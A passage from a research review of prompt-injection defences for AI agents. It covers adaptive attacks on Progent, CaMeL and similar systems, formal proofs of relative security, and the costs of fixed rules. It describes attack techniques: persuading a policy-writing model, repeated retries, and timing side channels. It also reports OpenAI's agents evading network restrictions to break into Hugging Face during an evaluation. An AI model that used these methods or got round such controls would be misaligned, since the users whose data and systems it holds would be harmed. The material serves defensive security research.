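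### When the attacker knows the defence

A benchmark such as AgentDojo contains attacks written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human testers eventually succeeded against all of them. The defences were mainly special prompts, additional training and classifiers, so the results provide little direct evidence about labels. They do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark can be badly misleading.

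Narisetty and colleagues apply this warning to CaMeL, FIDES, RTBAS and similar systems. They claim in their abstract that these defences have been validated only on fixed sets of attacks, which is too strong. They mention in the paper itself that Progent's developers attacked the model that writes Progent's policies, with success rates of about 0.5–4.2%. Retests of Progent and CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks, also found unsuitable policies and excessive blocking. But the general criticism is fair, because nobody has yet tested these systems together in one independent evaluation with strong attacks designed for each.

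Narisetty and colleagues ran an initial test of an adapted attack against Progent. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies, and repeated the experiment three times. The attack presented the malicious action as a harmless, approved step to get the policy-writing model to permit it.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
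|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording was less effective on the agent itself. The low number could therefore be due to a weak attack about as easily as to a strong defence. The test covered only eight user tasks in each of three areas, and in one area no attack worked even without a defence. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that is building security tools for agents on the same principle, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

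No model writes the policy for a label check like the one in FIDES, so an attacker has none to persuade. The attacker has to find a mislabeled source, harm that the policy permits, a user who approves too readily, or a side channel such as CaMeL's retry loop.

There is even less evidence on how well the estimates work under attack. CausalArmor's adaptive attacker didn't try to lower the defense's influence scores, and the NeuroTaint and Sightline papers report no test against an adaptive attacker. Munirathinam's synonym detector failed completely against an adaptive attacker who had studied it.

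A defence that works only most of the time is especially vulnerable to repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time (calculated), so some cases evidently resist much longer than others. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not a tracker's, but an attacker who can rewrite a web page can also retry against a tracker.

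### Defences that a proof assistant has checked

Mathematical proof can cover attacks that no benchmark contains. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) assumes that the attacker controls how the model responds to untrusted text. Dongol then asks whether this control lets the attacker learn anything that an uncorrupted agent would never reveal.

He compares two agents with the same plan and the same security monitor. In the first, the model may obey planted instructions. In the second, the reference agent, it never does. Two runs of an agent *leak* a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the user's secret is σ₁ in one run and σ₂ in the other, the attacker sends the same content in both, and the attacker sees different results. The first agent is *relatively secure* if

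every pair of secrets that it leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks.

The attacker may need to send the reference agent different content to make it leak the same pair. Suppose a user wants the agent to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing new, because an ordinary meeting request would also have revealed it. An instruction to include a password reset code reveals something that a meeting request would not. Noninterference would reject both disclosures, even though the user wanted the calendar to be available.

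Dongol classified 25 small example agents, using the proof assistant Isabelle to check the proofs. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Take away the sending tool before the first untrusted text arrives | Secure |
| Take it away after that text arrives | Leaks |
| User approves the sending tool, with any content | Leaks |
| User approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see when each step happens |
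| Quarantined model with tags like CaMeL's | Secure, unless the attacker can see the agent's requests |
| The same kind of tags, but the plan branches on a tagged answer | Leaks |
| Mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model respects the marking |

Approving an exact message fails to prevent leaks when the attacker can observe timing. A planted instruction can make the agent try to send a secret, which the monitor allows only if the secret matches the approved message. The message then leaves one step early, which reveals the match. Such a leak would rarely matter in practice, but it shows how much a security verdict depends on what the attacker can see.

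None of the 25 agents uses an estimate of influence. Marking text as a defence depends on the model's behaviour, so it has no guarantee when the attacker controls that behaviour. Removing labels based on such an estimate would probably fail in the same way, unless the estimate's errors have a bound that also holds for hostile text.

The proofs cover only agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted text, and they concern only leaks, so they don't cover a payment to the wrong account. In most of them, the model obeys an instruction at moments fixed in advance, and each instruction causes a single call. A monitor that refuses every call also counts as secure. The definition can even accept a serious leak. Suppose the agent's normal task is to tell outsiders whether they have guessed a secret correctly. Some guess then distinguishes any two secrets, so an agent that follows a planted instruction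 to send the whole secret still counts as relatively secure. Dongol acknowledges this and offers a stricter definition for the amount revealed in one run.

### Blocking too much or trusting too much

The argument for fixed rules is that persuasion has no effect on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can read such rules, check them against a specification, and tighten them without allowing anything they already blocked. But the rules protect only the routes they cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, they got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. The restrictions didn't account for that service's ability to make outside requests on the agents' behalf.

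Fixed rules also prevent useful work. With ELBA, the number of completed tasks dropped by at least a third. Some tasks require untrusted text to determine an action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email contains a request for one. In these cases, RTBAS and CaMeL ask the user for approval, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can then try to deceive the user. If users tire of the requests and approve everything, these systems may protect them less than an imperfect estimate that interrupts them less often.

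A defense that relies on an estimate can permit the meeting-room booking and stop the misdirected email. CausalArmor only slightly reduces the number of completed tasks, which suggests that this approach can work in practice. But an attacker can search for errors in the estimate, and that matters much more for a payment than for an internal draft that somebody will review.

The estimate is also less dangerous if it can only add restrictions, not remove them, because the fixed rule still applies when the estimate is wrong. For instance, the looser FIDES policy allows a link-free summary of the supplier's public page to go to any recipient. An influence test could be added so that the email needs confirmation when the page seems to have influenced the choice of recipient. If the test failed to detect that the page had led the agent to pick the finance director, the email would go out, as it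 would have without the test.
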